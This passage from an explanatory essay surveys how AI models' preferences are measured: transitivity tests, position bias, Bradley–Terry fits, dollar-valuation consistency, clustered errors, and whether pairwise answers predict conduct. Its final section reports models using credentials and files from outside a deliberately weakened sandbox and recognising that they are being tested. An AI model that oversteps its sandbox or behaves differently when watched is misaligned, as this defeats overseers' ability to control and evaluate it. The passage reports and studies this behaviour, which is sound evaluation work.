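Failing the mixture test doesn't always mean the answers are incoherent. Some sets of answers passed the high-certainty test but failed the mixture test. Shares of 99%, 99% and 90%, for example, would produce this result. The size of each failure matters, but the paper does not give a number for the error it allowed.

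Each set also used only one presentation order, so position bias could cause failures, as in the example with the storage account. The bias was evidently strong, since reversing the order changed the ranking or the transitivity violations in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In Grok's fourth set, physically harming someone or something went from the worst act to the second least serious. Position bias can also produce a false pass. If researchers always use the same list of principles to decide which act to show first, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce that list as a perfectly transitive ranking.

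When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture tests, with similar rankings. Gemini passed the mixture test on its average, although none of its 12 sets had passed. The researchers call this an aggregation artefact and say that the averaged rankings matched no individual set. In their table, however, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in both orders of the fourth set.

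Their warning about averaging applies better to severity than to order. Averaging over the two orders removes a known bias, but averaging over severity combines questions about different acts, and a model may reasonably rank the principles differently when the acts change. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so the improvement could come from either. Averaging only over the two orders, within each set of acts, would be a fairer test of whether a model ranks those acts consistently.

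### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

Position also matters when language models judge the quality of other models' responses. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two older OpenAI models to compare responses from three chatbots to the same instruction, so they averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses. GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on the chatbots, and most often when all three were similar in ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo was non-transitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

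The order of the responses affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes produced cycles even when it favoured the same response in both orders for all three pairs, so position bias is not the only cause of cycles. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of non-transitive verdicts.

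After averaging over all the instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots. They did find "soft" non-transitivity, which they define as a departure from the Bradley–Terry prediction. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, its own responses had a 50% win rate against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's had a 68% win rate against Claude 3 Opus's. From these two rates, Bradley–Terry predicts a 68% win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed rate was 72%. This still meets the strong standard, which requires only that the rate be at least 68%. Other single scales could fit all three win rates, so soft non-transitivity is not evidence of several rankings.

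### Several rankings, several attributes or correlated noise

*Correlated noise* can make a system violate the strong standard even when its choices are sensible. A system that nearly always takes $510,000 over $500,000 might still choose either sum over an apartment only 55% of the time. For the larger sum, the strong standard requires a much higher rate. Chawla and colleagues' moral dilemmas contain similar cases, because each option combines a type of person with whether they are crossing legally. A model could reliably sacrifice a doctor who crosses illegally rather than one who crosses legally, and still be nearly undecided between either doctor and an athlete.

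Pairwise shares can't fully separate this explanation from *several rankings*. If the noise can take any form and be correlated in any way, each draw of it puts the options in some order, so the result is a mixture of rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two explanations apart without modelling the correlations.

*Several attributes* can produce much stronger cycles. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a model in which each option has a score on each of three attributes, and the option that comes out ahead on at least two of them wins:

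| Option | Cost | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Horse | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Storage account | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The attribute names are only illustrative, and higher scores are better. The kayak beats the horse on cost and speed, the horse beats the storage account on speed and comfort, and the storage account beats the kayak on cost and comfort. If these differences are large relative to the noise, each option beats the next in this cycle nearly every time.

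The strength of a cycle can therefore help researchers choose between explanations. The table shows the highest level that all three win rates in a cycle can reach together:

| Explanation | Can it break the strong standard? | Limit for a three-option cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One scale with equal, independent noise | No | No cycle |
| One scale with normal noise, unequal or correlated | Yes | No cycle |
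| One scale with independent noise of any shape | Yes | About 62% |
| Several rankings | Yes | About 67% |
| Several attributes | Yes | Nearly 100% |

The limit for several rankings is two-thirds because no single ranking can match more than two of the three choices in a cycle. A cycle with shares of 80% would rule out any mixture of rankings, provided that position and label habits did not cause it. A violation of the strong standard without a cycle is much less informative, and unequal noise is the simplest explanation to try first.

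Strong cycles may be rare. In data from competitive play of the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*, Makhijani and Ugander found cycles in 476 of the 6,545 possible groups of three characters. In the model they fitted, the strongest cycle reached only 59%. Researchers could run a similar check on language models using the 60 sets of probabilities that Wasson and colleagues published. They could average the log-odds over the two orders for each pair of acts, then look for cycles in which all three shares are above two-thirds.

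## Testing whether strength of preference is stable

A system might choose the kayak over the horse in 60% of its answers to one wording of a question and in 99% of its answers to another. The order of the two options is stable, but the strength of the preference is not. A stable order is enough to rank the options, but calculating an exchange rate, or any other figure that depends on the distance between two scores, also requires a stable strength.

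### Why one prompt cannot test the scale

Buchanan and Foster show that when a language model answers with a single token, the formula that turns logits into probabilities is exactly a random utility model. Each token's value is its logit, and the token with the highest sum of value and random noise, multiplied by the temperature, is chosen. If the noise is independent for each token and follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the formula gives it. This is the Bradley–Terry model for two tokens and the *multinomial logit* model for more.

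A perfect fit within one prompt is no evidence of a stable preference. Suppose the letters "A", "B" and "C" have logits of 6, 5 and 3. Any three numbers can be put in order, so the preferences can't form a cycle. The odds of "A" against "B" are e^1, or about 2.7 to one, and they stay the same if the software blocks "C". Both results would also hold for an untrained model with random weights.

If researchers remove option C from the question itself, the model computes new logits, and those for "A" and "B" could be anything. Only comparisons between prompts can test the scale. Buchanan and Foster write a letter's logit as κ times the option's value, plus a constant that may differ between prompts. Subtracting one logit from another in the same prompt cancels the constant, but κ and the values must stay the same across prompts, which nothing in the software guarantees.

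### Six indices for twelve models

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models choices between financial portfolios. The models answered with one letter, without extended reasoning. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation, a measure of risk, between 10% and 55%. The researchers read the logits of seven open-weight models. For the five proprietary models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated the probability of each answer from repeated responses.

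They scored each model on six indices, where 1 is perfect:

| Index | What it measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How much probability goes to the permitted letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Whether two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | How often a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is ahead | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | How often the third comparison agrees with the order implied by the first two | 0.857–1.000 |
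| Continuity | Whether the odds pass through even as one portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether the log-odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu | 0.122–0.920 |

The completeness index measures only whether a model answers with one of the letters, which is a narrower property than having complete preferences. Llama 3.1 70B scored lowest because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

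Eleven models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. Buchanan and Foster call independence of irrelevant alternatives the weakest property, but 11 of the 12 models scored lower on reflexivity. Reflexivity here directly measures position bias, which the researchers removed from most of the other tests by averaging the log-odds over both orders.

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Monotonicity and transitivity depend only on which option is preferred, and continuity only on whether the preferred option changes. Reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives use a stricter formula, 2/(1 + e^d), where d is the size of the unwanted gap or shift in log-odds. The score is 1 when d is zero, 0.5 when d is 1.1, and about 0.12 when d is 2.7. If the researchers had scored transitivity by whether the gaps between portfolios add up, as the Bradley–Terry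 model requires, its scores would probably have been lower too.

The formula also gives better scores to models that barely distinguish between options. Buchanan and Foster estimated κ, the change in log-odds when an option's value rises by the equivalent of one percentage point of return, as 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma had the lowest score for independence of irrelevant alternatives (0.122) and Llama had the highest (0.920). If we treat each score as one typical shift and divide by κ, adding the third portfolio changed Gemma's valuation by about 1.8 points of return and Llama's by about 4.2. By this measure, Llama's values were less stable, although its score was much better.

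A fine-tuning experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same risk preference, with κ set at 1, 2 and 4. As κ rose, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. At a κ of 4, the larger scale alone would have lowered the index only to about 0.80, so the rest of the fall reflects a real loss of stability.

### When a third option changes the first two

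Sensible choosers can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third is added. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a red kayak or a horse, and a blue kayak is added. If they don't care about colour, they would still choose the horse half the time and split the rest evenly between the kayaks, but the property would require them to choose each option a third of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960, and it is usually illustrated with red and blue buses. According to *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), people's odds also change when researchers add a decoy that is clearly worse than one of the other options.

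Adding the blue kayak mainly reduces how often the red one is chosen, which a random utility model can explain if the noise in their utilities is correlated. Such a model can't explain an option becoming *more* popular when the menu grows, because if the values and the noise don't depend on the menu, any option on the shorter menu that beats everything else on the longer one also beats everything else on the shorter one.

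Language models can break this weaker rule too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an illustrative case from a survey question about how important family is. When the answers include "not at all important", a model assigns 84% probability to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without that answer, the figures are 75% and 15%. Including it raises the share of "very important" by nine points, even though the added answer itself gets very little probability. Neither a fixed scale, whatever the noise, nor a mixture of rankings could produce this result, so the set of answers offered has changed the values themselves.

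### Why the order can survive

A shift in log-odds reverses a choice only if it favours the less preferred option and is larger than the original gap. GPT-4o scored 0.301 for independence of irrelevant alternatives, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 1.7 in log-odds. The table applies a shift of that size to the average gaps that Buchanan and Foster measured in the open-weight models. The last column gives the share of pairs in which those models chose the same position in both orders.

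| Kind of pair | Average gap | Favourite's share before and after a shift of 1.7 | Same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 6.1 | 99.8%, then 98.8% | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 4.2 | 98.5%, then 92% | 14% |
| About equal in value by the researchers' formula | 1.8 | 86%, then 52% | 42% |

The first row shows how a model can have perfect monotonicity and unstable log-odds. A shift of 1.7 in log-odds changes the odds by a factor of more than five, but twenty answers would rarely show the difference between 99.8% and 98.8%. The same shift nearly erases the preference in the last row.

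Even the order can depend on the wording. Buchanan and Foster value a portfolio as its expected return minus β times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, so a higher β means more aversion to risk. Suppose a safer portfolio has a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation, and a riskier one has 12% and 30%. The riskier one returns two points more, but its sum of squares is 544 higher, so a model should prefer it only if β is below 2/544, or about 0.0037.

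For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with a neutral rewording and 0.0002 with the options in a compact table. The preferred portfolio therefore changes, but both preferences are very weak. The fitted formula gives the safer portfolio a share of 53% with the original wording and the riskier one 51% with the table. For Gemma 4 31B, β was between 0.0044 and 0.0050 with all three wordings. Gemma clearly favours the safer portfolio each time, but the strength of that preference varies, with a share between 62% and 74%.

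Reasoning before choosing can also change the strength of a model's preferences. When the researchers asked four of the open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing, κ rose in all four, and nearly fivefold in Llama 3.1 8B. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two. The six indices therefore describe immediate answers, which may differ from the choices a model makes after reasoning.

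### Portfolios and moral dilemmas

These results look more orderly than those of Chawla and colleagues, who found violations of strong stochastic transitivity in moral dilemmas. But Buchanan and Foster used a different standard, a transitivity index that counts only cycles. The options being compared may also help explain the difference.

Every portfolio has the same two attributes, so a model can value all of them with one formula. The people in the runaway-car dilemmas differ in several ways, including age, occupation and whether they are crossing legally. Age matters when comparing a child with a doctor, while a comparison between two doctors may depend only on which one is crossing illegally. If the attribute that decides the choice changes from pair to pair, the gaps need not add up.

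This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study varied the number of attributes. Two attributes also don't guarantee a good fit. Buchanan and Foster's formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds for pairs chosen to differ widely in return and risk, but only 48% to 71% for randomly selected pairs. Some of that drop is expected, since a formula explains a larger share of the variation when the options differ more.

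Researchers could test whether complexity is the cause by reducing the dilemmas to two numbers, such as how many people a rescue would save and its chance of success. They could also add attributes to the portfolios, such as an industry and a country. If complexity is the cause, responses should become more consistent for the dilemmas and less consistent for the portfolios.

### Whether stated payments agree

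Another way to measure strength of preference is to ask for a dollar amount. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's dollar answers are consistent with each other. They gave six models a short description of a user's preferences and asked what that user would pay. The answers are therefore judgements about someone else's preferences rather than the model's own, but measuring strength requires a stable scale in either case.

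The researchers asked the model for the most the user would pay for an item. They also gave it two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose the model's answers to the first question are $400 for a flight listed at $220 and $450 for one listed at $360. The first flight is then worth $180 more than its price to the user and the second $90 more, so the second would have to be $90 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model's direct answer is a $40 reduction, its answers disagree by $50, or 17% of the average listed price.

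Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. For each type of item and each user description, they then found the dollar values that best fitted all the answers. The table gives the typical remaining error as a percentage of listed prices. The last two columns show how many of 48 comparisons between the two kinds of question differed by more than sampling error could explain, and in how many the answers clearly favoured opposite options.

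| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Disagreed | Opposite options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

As with the portfolios, the amounts disagreed far more often than the choices did. But the test for opposite choices was stricter, because it required both estimates to be clearly different from zero.

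Qwen had the fewest detectable disagreements and the largest error on hotels. Its answers probably varied more between draws, which makes a disagreement of any given size harder to detect. A count of significant disagreements can therefore make a noisy model look consistent, so error size is the better basis for comparing models.

The hotel errors are not directly comparable with the others. Each hotel fit had only three values to match 23 answers, while each flight fit had 19 values to match 38. A fit with more values can match inconsistent answers more closely, which lowers its error.

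Ford and colleagues also divided a change in one attribute, such as an apartment's floor area, into smaller steps. If the answers come from one set of values, the payments for the steps should add up to the payment for the whole change. Depending on the model, the average mismatch was between 0.5% and 8% of the price with two steps, and between 10% and 36% with 16. A small bias in the same direction at each step would make the mismatch grow this way, since a $5 error repeated 16 times becomes $80. The test covered only four such changes.

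The method assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price. This fails for a traveller with a fixed budget, and one of the hotel prices was $1,000 a night. The amount people say they would pay also depends on how researchers ask, and the study did not ask people the same questions. The results are good evidence that the two kinds of question are not interchangeable, but they don't show that language models are less consistent than the users they stand in for.

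### Repeated answers are not independent respondents

Ford and colleagues used one wording for each kind of question, so their 15 repeats share any quirk in it.

Suppose a system's true rates of choosing the kayak over the horse are 95%, 90%, 20% and 15% under four wordings, and researchers collect ten answers for each. The average rate is 55%. If they treat the 40 answers as 40 independent respondents, the standard error is

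√(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 0.08

But if they want to know how the system would answer across similar wordings in general, they have only four independent observations. The standard deviation of the four rates is 0.43, so the standard error is

0.43 / √4 ≈ 0.22

Collecting 1,000 answers per wording would reduce the first figure to 0.008 and leave the second at 0.22. A 95% confidence interval based on four wordings would need a multiplier of about 3.2 instead of the usual 2, and here the interval would cover every rate from 0% to 100%. The researchers would know the system's answers to these four questions well but would have learned very little about its general preference.

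The correct standard error for the average over just these four wordings is about 0.05. The pooled figure of 0.08 is therefore too high for that narrow question and far too low for the general one. The average is also a poor summary, since the system strongly favours the kayak under two wordings and the horse under the other two, so researchers should report all four rates.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* gives as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per wording and ρ is the share of total variation due to differences between wordings. In this example ρ is about 0.64, so the design effect is 6.8 and the 40 answers give about as much information as six independent ones. If the wording made no difference, ρ would be zero and all 40 answers would count as independent.

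The right unit depends on what the researchers want to generalise about. For an average over many questions, Nadaf treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, because they share a topic and a level of difficulty. This reduced 195 rows of data to 75 units in one set of tests.

Models can also be too closely related to count separately. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording lowered the agreement of language models acting as judges by more than sampling noise could explain. Treating models from the same company as independent overstated the precision of this result by 1.4 to 1.6 times. After a correction for this, the evidence that the effect was large enough to matter held up for only two of the four tasks.

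### What three options reveal that pairs cannot

A change of wording that makes the red kayak more attractive will probably do the same for the blue one. This correlated noise affects predictions about choices among three or more options, but *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise answers can't reveal it.

In a Thurstone model with correlated noise, the share of answers favouring one option in a pair depends on the means, the variances and the correlation together. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same shares for every pair, so more pairwise answers can't distinguish between them.

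The simplest case is a red kayak, a blue kayak and a horse with equal means. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. The table shows what happens when researchers ask for a ranking of all three, assuming that the noise has the same variance for each option and that the horse's noise is independent:

| Correlation between the kayaks | Any pair | Horse ranked first | Horse ranked between the kayaks |
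|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 43% | 14% |
| Nearly 1 | 50% | 50% | Nearly 0% |

When the two kayaks rise and fall together, they tend to finish next to each other, which puts the horse first or last. About 200 rankings would usually be enough to tell 43% from 33%.

Researchers don't need complete rankings if they have both pairwise choices and choices of the best of three. The blue kayak beats the horse if blue is the best of the three or if the ranking is red kayak, blue kayak, horse. The probability of that ranking is therefore the probability that blue beats the horse minus the probability that blue is the best of the three. With a correlation of 0.8, this is 50% − 29%, or 21%.

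Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that such data determine all the means and correlations, except for the zero point and unit of the scale and any noise that affects every option equally. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* explains that the number of answers required does not grow exponentially with the number of options, and in the paper's guarantee it grows roughly with the square. But halving the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options multiplies the required number by about 17 million. This is an upper limit rather than a practical estimate, but language models may need many more answers because they often give the same answer every time, which makes some rankings very rare.

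In simulated data with strong correlations and equal means, a model fitted to choices among three predicted 79% of new choices correctly, while one fitted to pairs did no better than chance. Three-way choices helped less with people's real ratings of films, jokes and sushi. For one set of sushi rankings, accuracy was 68% with three-way choices, 65% with pairs, and 66% with a standard logit model that ignores correlations. Average popularity explained most of these choices.

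The proof also assumes that an option keeps the same value on every menu, but Buchanan and Foster's results and the survey example both suggest that language models violate this assumption. If the horse comes first in 43% of three-way rankings, the cause might be correlated noise between the kayaks, or the longer menu might have made the horse more attractive. Researchers can test for a menu effect by asking about each pair separately under the same set of wordings. If the horse beats the red kayak in 50% of direct comparisons but finishes above it in 65% of the rankings, the menu has changed the values, and the rankings can't be used to estimate the correlation.

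## Whether pairwise answers predict what the system does

A preference scale could stay the same under every wording and set of options and still describe only how a system answers questions. Most reasons for measuring preferences concern what the system does in other situations, so researchers need separate evidence that its answers predict its behavior.

### Choosing a response and producing one

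When a user asks for a birthday present idea, a chatbot can suggest anything, ask about the recipient or decline to help, but a pairwise question gives it only two presents to compare, such as a kayak and a horse. Judging replies is also a different ability from writing them. A system might pick the careful reply over the careless one in every comparison and still write careless replies itself.

In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) makes this a general argument about evaluation. A principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what to do with an unclear request. The system might ask a clarifying question, answer tentatively, refuse or offer a limited alternative, and its choice among these is how it applies the principle. A data set of fixed pairs can't show how often the system does each one, because the system didn't write the responses. It also misses effects that build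 up over a conversation, where each reply influences the next.

Razeghi also puts a limit on how misleading fixed responses can be. Let p(y) be the system's probability of giving response y, and d(y) the share of that response in the data set. Each response has a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how bad it is. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − d(y)|

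According to Razeghi's bound, the average loss of the system's own responses differs from the average loss in the data set by at most 2 × TV.

The chatbot answers 60% of risky medical questions, refuses 10% and warns in 30%. If the data set contains one answer and one refusal for each question, TV is ½(0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 0.4. If every warning is badly worded and has a loss of 1, while all other responses have a loss of 0, the average loss is 0.3 in use and 0 in the data set. The bound allows a difference of 0.8, but when losses lie between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed TV, which is 0.4. The factor of 2 in the bound is necessary only if losses can also be negative.

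The bound is less relevant to pairwise tests than it seems, because its formula leaves out the system's choice between responses. The average loss in the data set is the same for every system, since neither the responses nor their losses depend on which system the researchers are testing. Razeghi's point about missing responses is more useful. No number of choices between an answer and a refusal would reveal the badly worded warnings. To find those, researchers would have to sample the system's own replies, which they can also compare with a reference policy by computing log-ratios.

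### Open-ended decisions

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their fitted scores predict a model's choices when a question doesn't list the options. For example, they asked which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They counted how often the model's free-text answer named the option with the highest fitted score. This share rose with capability and exceeded 60% for the largest models.

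A rate of 60% is more impressive when there are more options, since guessing would succeed half the time with two and a tenth of the time with ten. Even a system that chose with exactly the probabilities its scores predict would fall short of 100%. If the kayak beats the horse 80% of the time and the horse beats the cloud storage account 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the kayak will win 74% of choices among all three. It is better to compare the observed rate with the rate that the fitted scores predict.

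The two formats can also agree for reasons other than what the system values. A famous painting is more likely to rank highly in both forced choices and free text simply because its name is common in the training data. The result is decent evidence that scores hold across formats, but it doesn't test what the system does, because writing about an imaginary fire is still answering a question.

In another check, Mazeika and colleagues placed the usual forced-choice questions after long records of software repair work. The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed, which shows that unrelated work doesn't disturb the answers. Testing instead whether the preferences affect the work would require looking at the code.

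### From principles to scenarios

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu and colleagues compared abstract principles with concrete decisions. They wrote 23 abstract questions, on subjects such as moral dilemmas, risk, fairness and reciprocity, and several scenarios for each. They asked each abstract question in ten paraphrases and recorded how often the model endorsed a given principle. They then recorded how often the model chose the option that matched the principle in the scenarios, and calculated the KL divergence of this second distribution from the first, which served as the reference.

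The share changed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The average KL divergences were further apart, at 0.697 and 0.424. Gu and colleagues conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's. But both measures are calculated from the models' answers, and KL divergence is more sensitive to changes from a near-unanimous starting point. A 40-point fall gives 0.51 nats if it starts at 90%, but 0.33 if it starts at 60%. GPT may only have been more decisive about the abstract questions. The difference between the average KL divergences is also only 1.3 times its standard error.

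The figures for one of Gemini's questions about risk are also inconsistent. The results list a change in share of 0.312 and a KL divergence of 0.000, but a shift that large can't give a divergence of zero.

Some of the shifts aren't inconsistencies. GPT agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then declined to swerve a car into two people to save five. The first answer doesn't imply that it should swerve. Another abstract question was whether *people* put looks before money in a partner, while in the scenarios the model was told that it was Peter or Kate and asked whom it liked. Its answer to the abstract question was a prediction about people rather than a statement of its own principle.

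GPT chose the more attractive partner when answering as Peter and the richer one when answering as Kate, although the partners' looks and incomes were the same in both cases. The richer partner was Option A both times, so a habit of always picking the same position can't explain the switch. When the researchers asked for a reason, GPT cited Kate's interest in compatibility and stability and did not mention gender. Asking a model to explain its choice is therefore a poor substitute for changing one detail and seeing whether the choice changes.

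The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the calculation because about 84% of its answers to the abstract questions were neutral, even though the questions required a choice. It did choose in the scenarios, so its shift may be the largest in the study. If it had named an option in every scenario, the change in decisiveness alone would have been ln(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats.

LitmusValues, which Chiu, Wang and colleagues present in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), compares models' choices in scenarios with their behaviour on a separate test. According to Mahajan and colleagues, who used its values and dilemmas to study neutral answers, the project began with 1,040 two-option questions about risks from advanced AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each into ten detailed situations, addressed to the model as "you". The final set has 3,000 dilemmas, and a model's choices in them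 determine how it ranks 16 values. Models generally ranked privacy high and creativity low, and their priorities differed between situations that affected humans and those that affected other AI systems.

Chiu and colleagues report that these values predict risky behaviour, both in the dilemmas and on HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models comply with harmful requests. The first result is partly circular because the risky choices are among those used to rank the values. HarmBench is a much better test because the model has to respond to a request instead of picking from a pair. But an association across models doesn't show that a value causes the behaviour, since developers who train heavily against harmful requests may change both. Some associations could also be due to chance. If none of the 16 values had a real connection with risky behaviour, 16 independent tests at the usual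 5% level would still produce at least one association about 56% of the time. Predicting the results of new models in advance would address that concern.

### Choices between tasks

Tasks suit these tests because a developer can actually assign them. Anthropic asks its models to choose between tasks as part of its research on model welfare, which considers whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Its 2025 test of Claude Opus 4 included two baselines, an opt-out that would end the conversation and a free choice that would let the model write whatever it liked. Anthropic set the opt-out's score at zero, so a negative score meant the model would rather do nothing than do the task.

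Opus 4's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. It had weaker preferences for free choice over assigned work and for easier tasks over harder ones, and the subject of the task made no measurable difference.

A follow-up experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reused the five tasks that Opus 4 had liked most, the five it had liked least and both baselines. The experimenter asked each model which of two tasks it wanted to do, using five wordings and two response formats. In the first format, the model could reply freely, including by refusing both tasks, and another model identified its choice. The second format required structured output naming one of the two tasks. The experimenter fitted Bradley–Terry scores separately for each model and format, again setting the opt-out's score to zero.

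Both models, in both formats, agreed on which tasks they rated above doing nothing. The sizes of the scores changed substantially, and for some tasks the confidence intervals in the two formats did not overlap. Free replies gave especially imprecise scores for the harmful tasks, because both models often refused to choose between two of them. Free replies also let the models reason before choosing, which may explain part of the difference.

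The experimenter then used the structured format to offer choices between sequences of two tasks, such as writing a poem and then designing a sea creature. If the scores measure how much a model favours each task, a sequence's score might equal the sum of its tasks' scores. Adding scores makes sense here only because doing nothing supplies a zero point. The sums correlated with the measured scores, but not closely. Haiku rated many single tasks above opting out but rated sequences of those tasks below it. This can be coherent, since many people would happily write one poem but not two. However, it means that single-task scores can mispredict whether the model would accept a longer job.

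Neither model had to do any of the tasks, so the experiment tests whether answers predict other answers. Wang and colleagues' models had to carry out the tasks they chose, which comes closer to testing what a system does.

Anthropic has since used pairwise comparisons over a larger set of 3,600 synthetic tasks, according to *Task Preferences*, a page in a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The best predictors of the models' choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was judged to be. Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work with room for independent exploration.

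In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model favoured more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. It was also somewhat more willing than earlier models to help the user when doing so conflicted with its own circumstances. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* found few surprises in that model's welfare assessment.

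According to *Model Welfare*, another page of the same summary, Anthropic remains deeply uncertain about its models' welfare but takes the possibility seriously. It has slightly more confidence in Mythos Preview's self-reports because the answers were less formulaic and harder to sway, and because the stated preferences correlated with the readings of linear probes for emotion representations in the model's activations.

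The probes provide evidence beyond the model's answers, but they don't measure its behavior. A request to build a weapon could raise a reading for fear because of its subject, whether or not that reading influences the choice. The preference against harmful tasks is the easiest in these tests to check, since developers already measure how often their models refuse such requests. A preference for creative work has no equally obvious behavioral measure, but researchers could check whether the model writes longer or better stories than reports, relative to an earlier model, or whether it turns ordinary assignments into creative ones.

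### Comparing the two departures

To find out whether a departure in answers is also a departure in conduct, researchers can measure both against the same reference policy. Suppose they ask an earlier checkpoint and the current system whether a chatbot should answer a risky medical question or warn the user. The checkpoint picks the warning half the time and the current system 75% of the time. They then send both models actual medical questions and classify the replies. The table shows three results they might get:

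| Measurement | Checkpoint | Current system | Log-odds shift towards warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise answers | 50% warn, 50% answer | 75% warn, 25% answer | +1.10 |
| Conduct, if it follows the answers | 10% warn, 60% answer | 30% warn, 60% answer | +1.10 |
| Conduct, if nothing has changed | 10% warn, 60% answer | 10% warn, 60% answer | 0 |
| Conduct, if it moves the other way | 10% warn, 60% answer | 5% warn, 65% answer | −0.77 |

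The current system answers more often than it warns in all three cases. Comparing how often it does each with its pairwise answers would therefore suggest a contradiction even in the first case, so it is fairer to compare the shifts.

A single case in which the pairwise answers and the behavior shift together is weak evidence that one predicts the other, because training that adds warnings everywhere would also produce it. The researchers should repeat the measurement on many subjects and check that behavior has changed most where the answers have changed most. The two changes don't have to be the same size, since the two kinds of prompt may have different scales. The researchers should record their predictions before they look at the behavior.

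An even better test would change the preferences deliberately. A method from Mazeika and colleagues could be a starting point. They had a language model play citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, each of whom voted between pairs of outcomes, and trained a model to match the vote shares. The training reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to new scenarios. Researchers could train a model this way on pairwise answers alone, then compare its ordinary work with that of a copy without this training. If the answers changed but the work didn't, the preference would affect only how the model answers pairwise questions.

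The evidence is mixed. The HarmBench result suggests that choices in dilemmas help predict responses to harmful requests. But the models in *Do LLMs Have Desires?* did not do better work for outcomes they had said they preferred. Refusing a request is very different from working harder, so a preference might predict one without the other.

### When the system recognises a test

All these comparisons depend on the system behaving the same way whether or not researchers are watching. Many pairwise questions are obviously tests. For example, one offers a choice between denying the Holocaust and subverting the school system, which hardly anyone outside a laboratory would ask a chatbot to make. In the follow-up experiment on task choices, Haiku declined both options and described them as requests designed to test it. GPT-5 mini made no such remarks, though it could have recognised the test without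 mentioning it.

The problem also affects direct measurements of behaviour. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could not be solved inside it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

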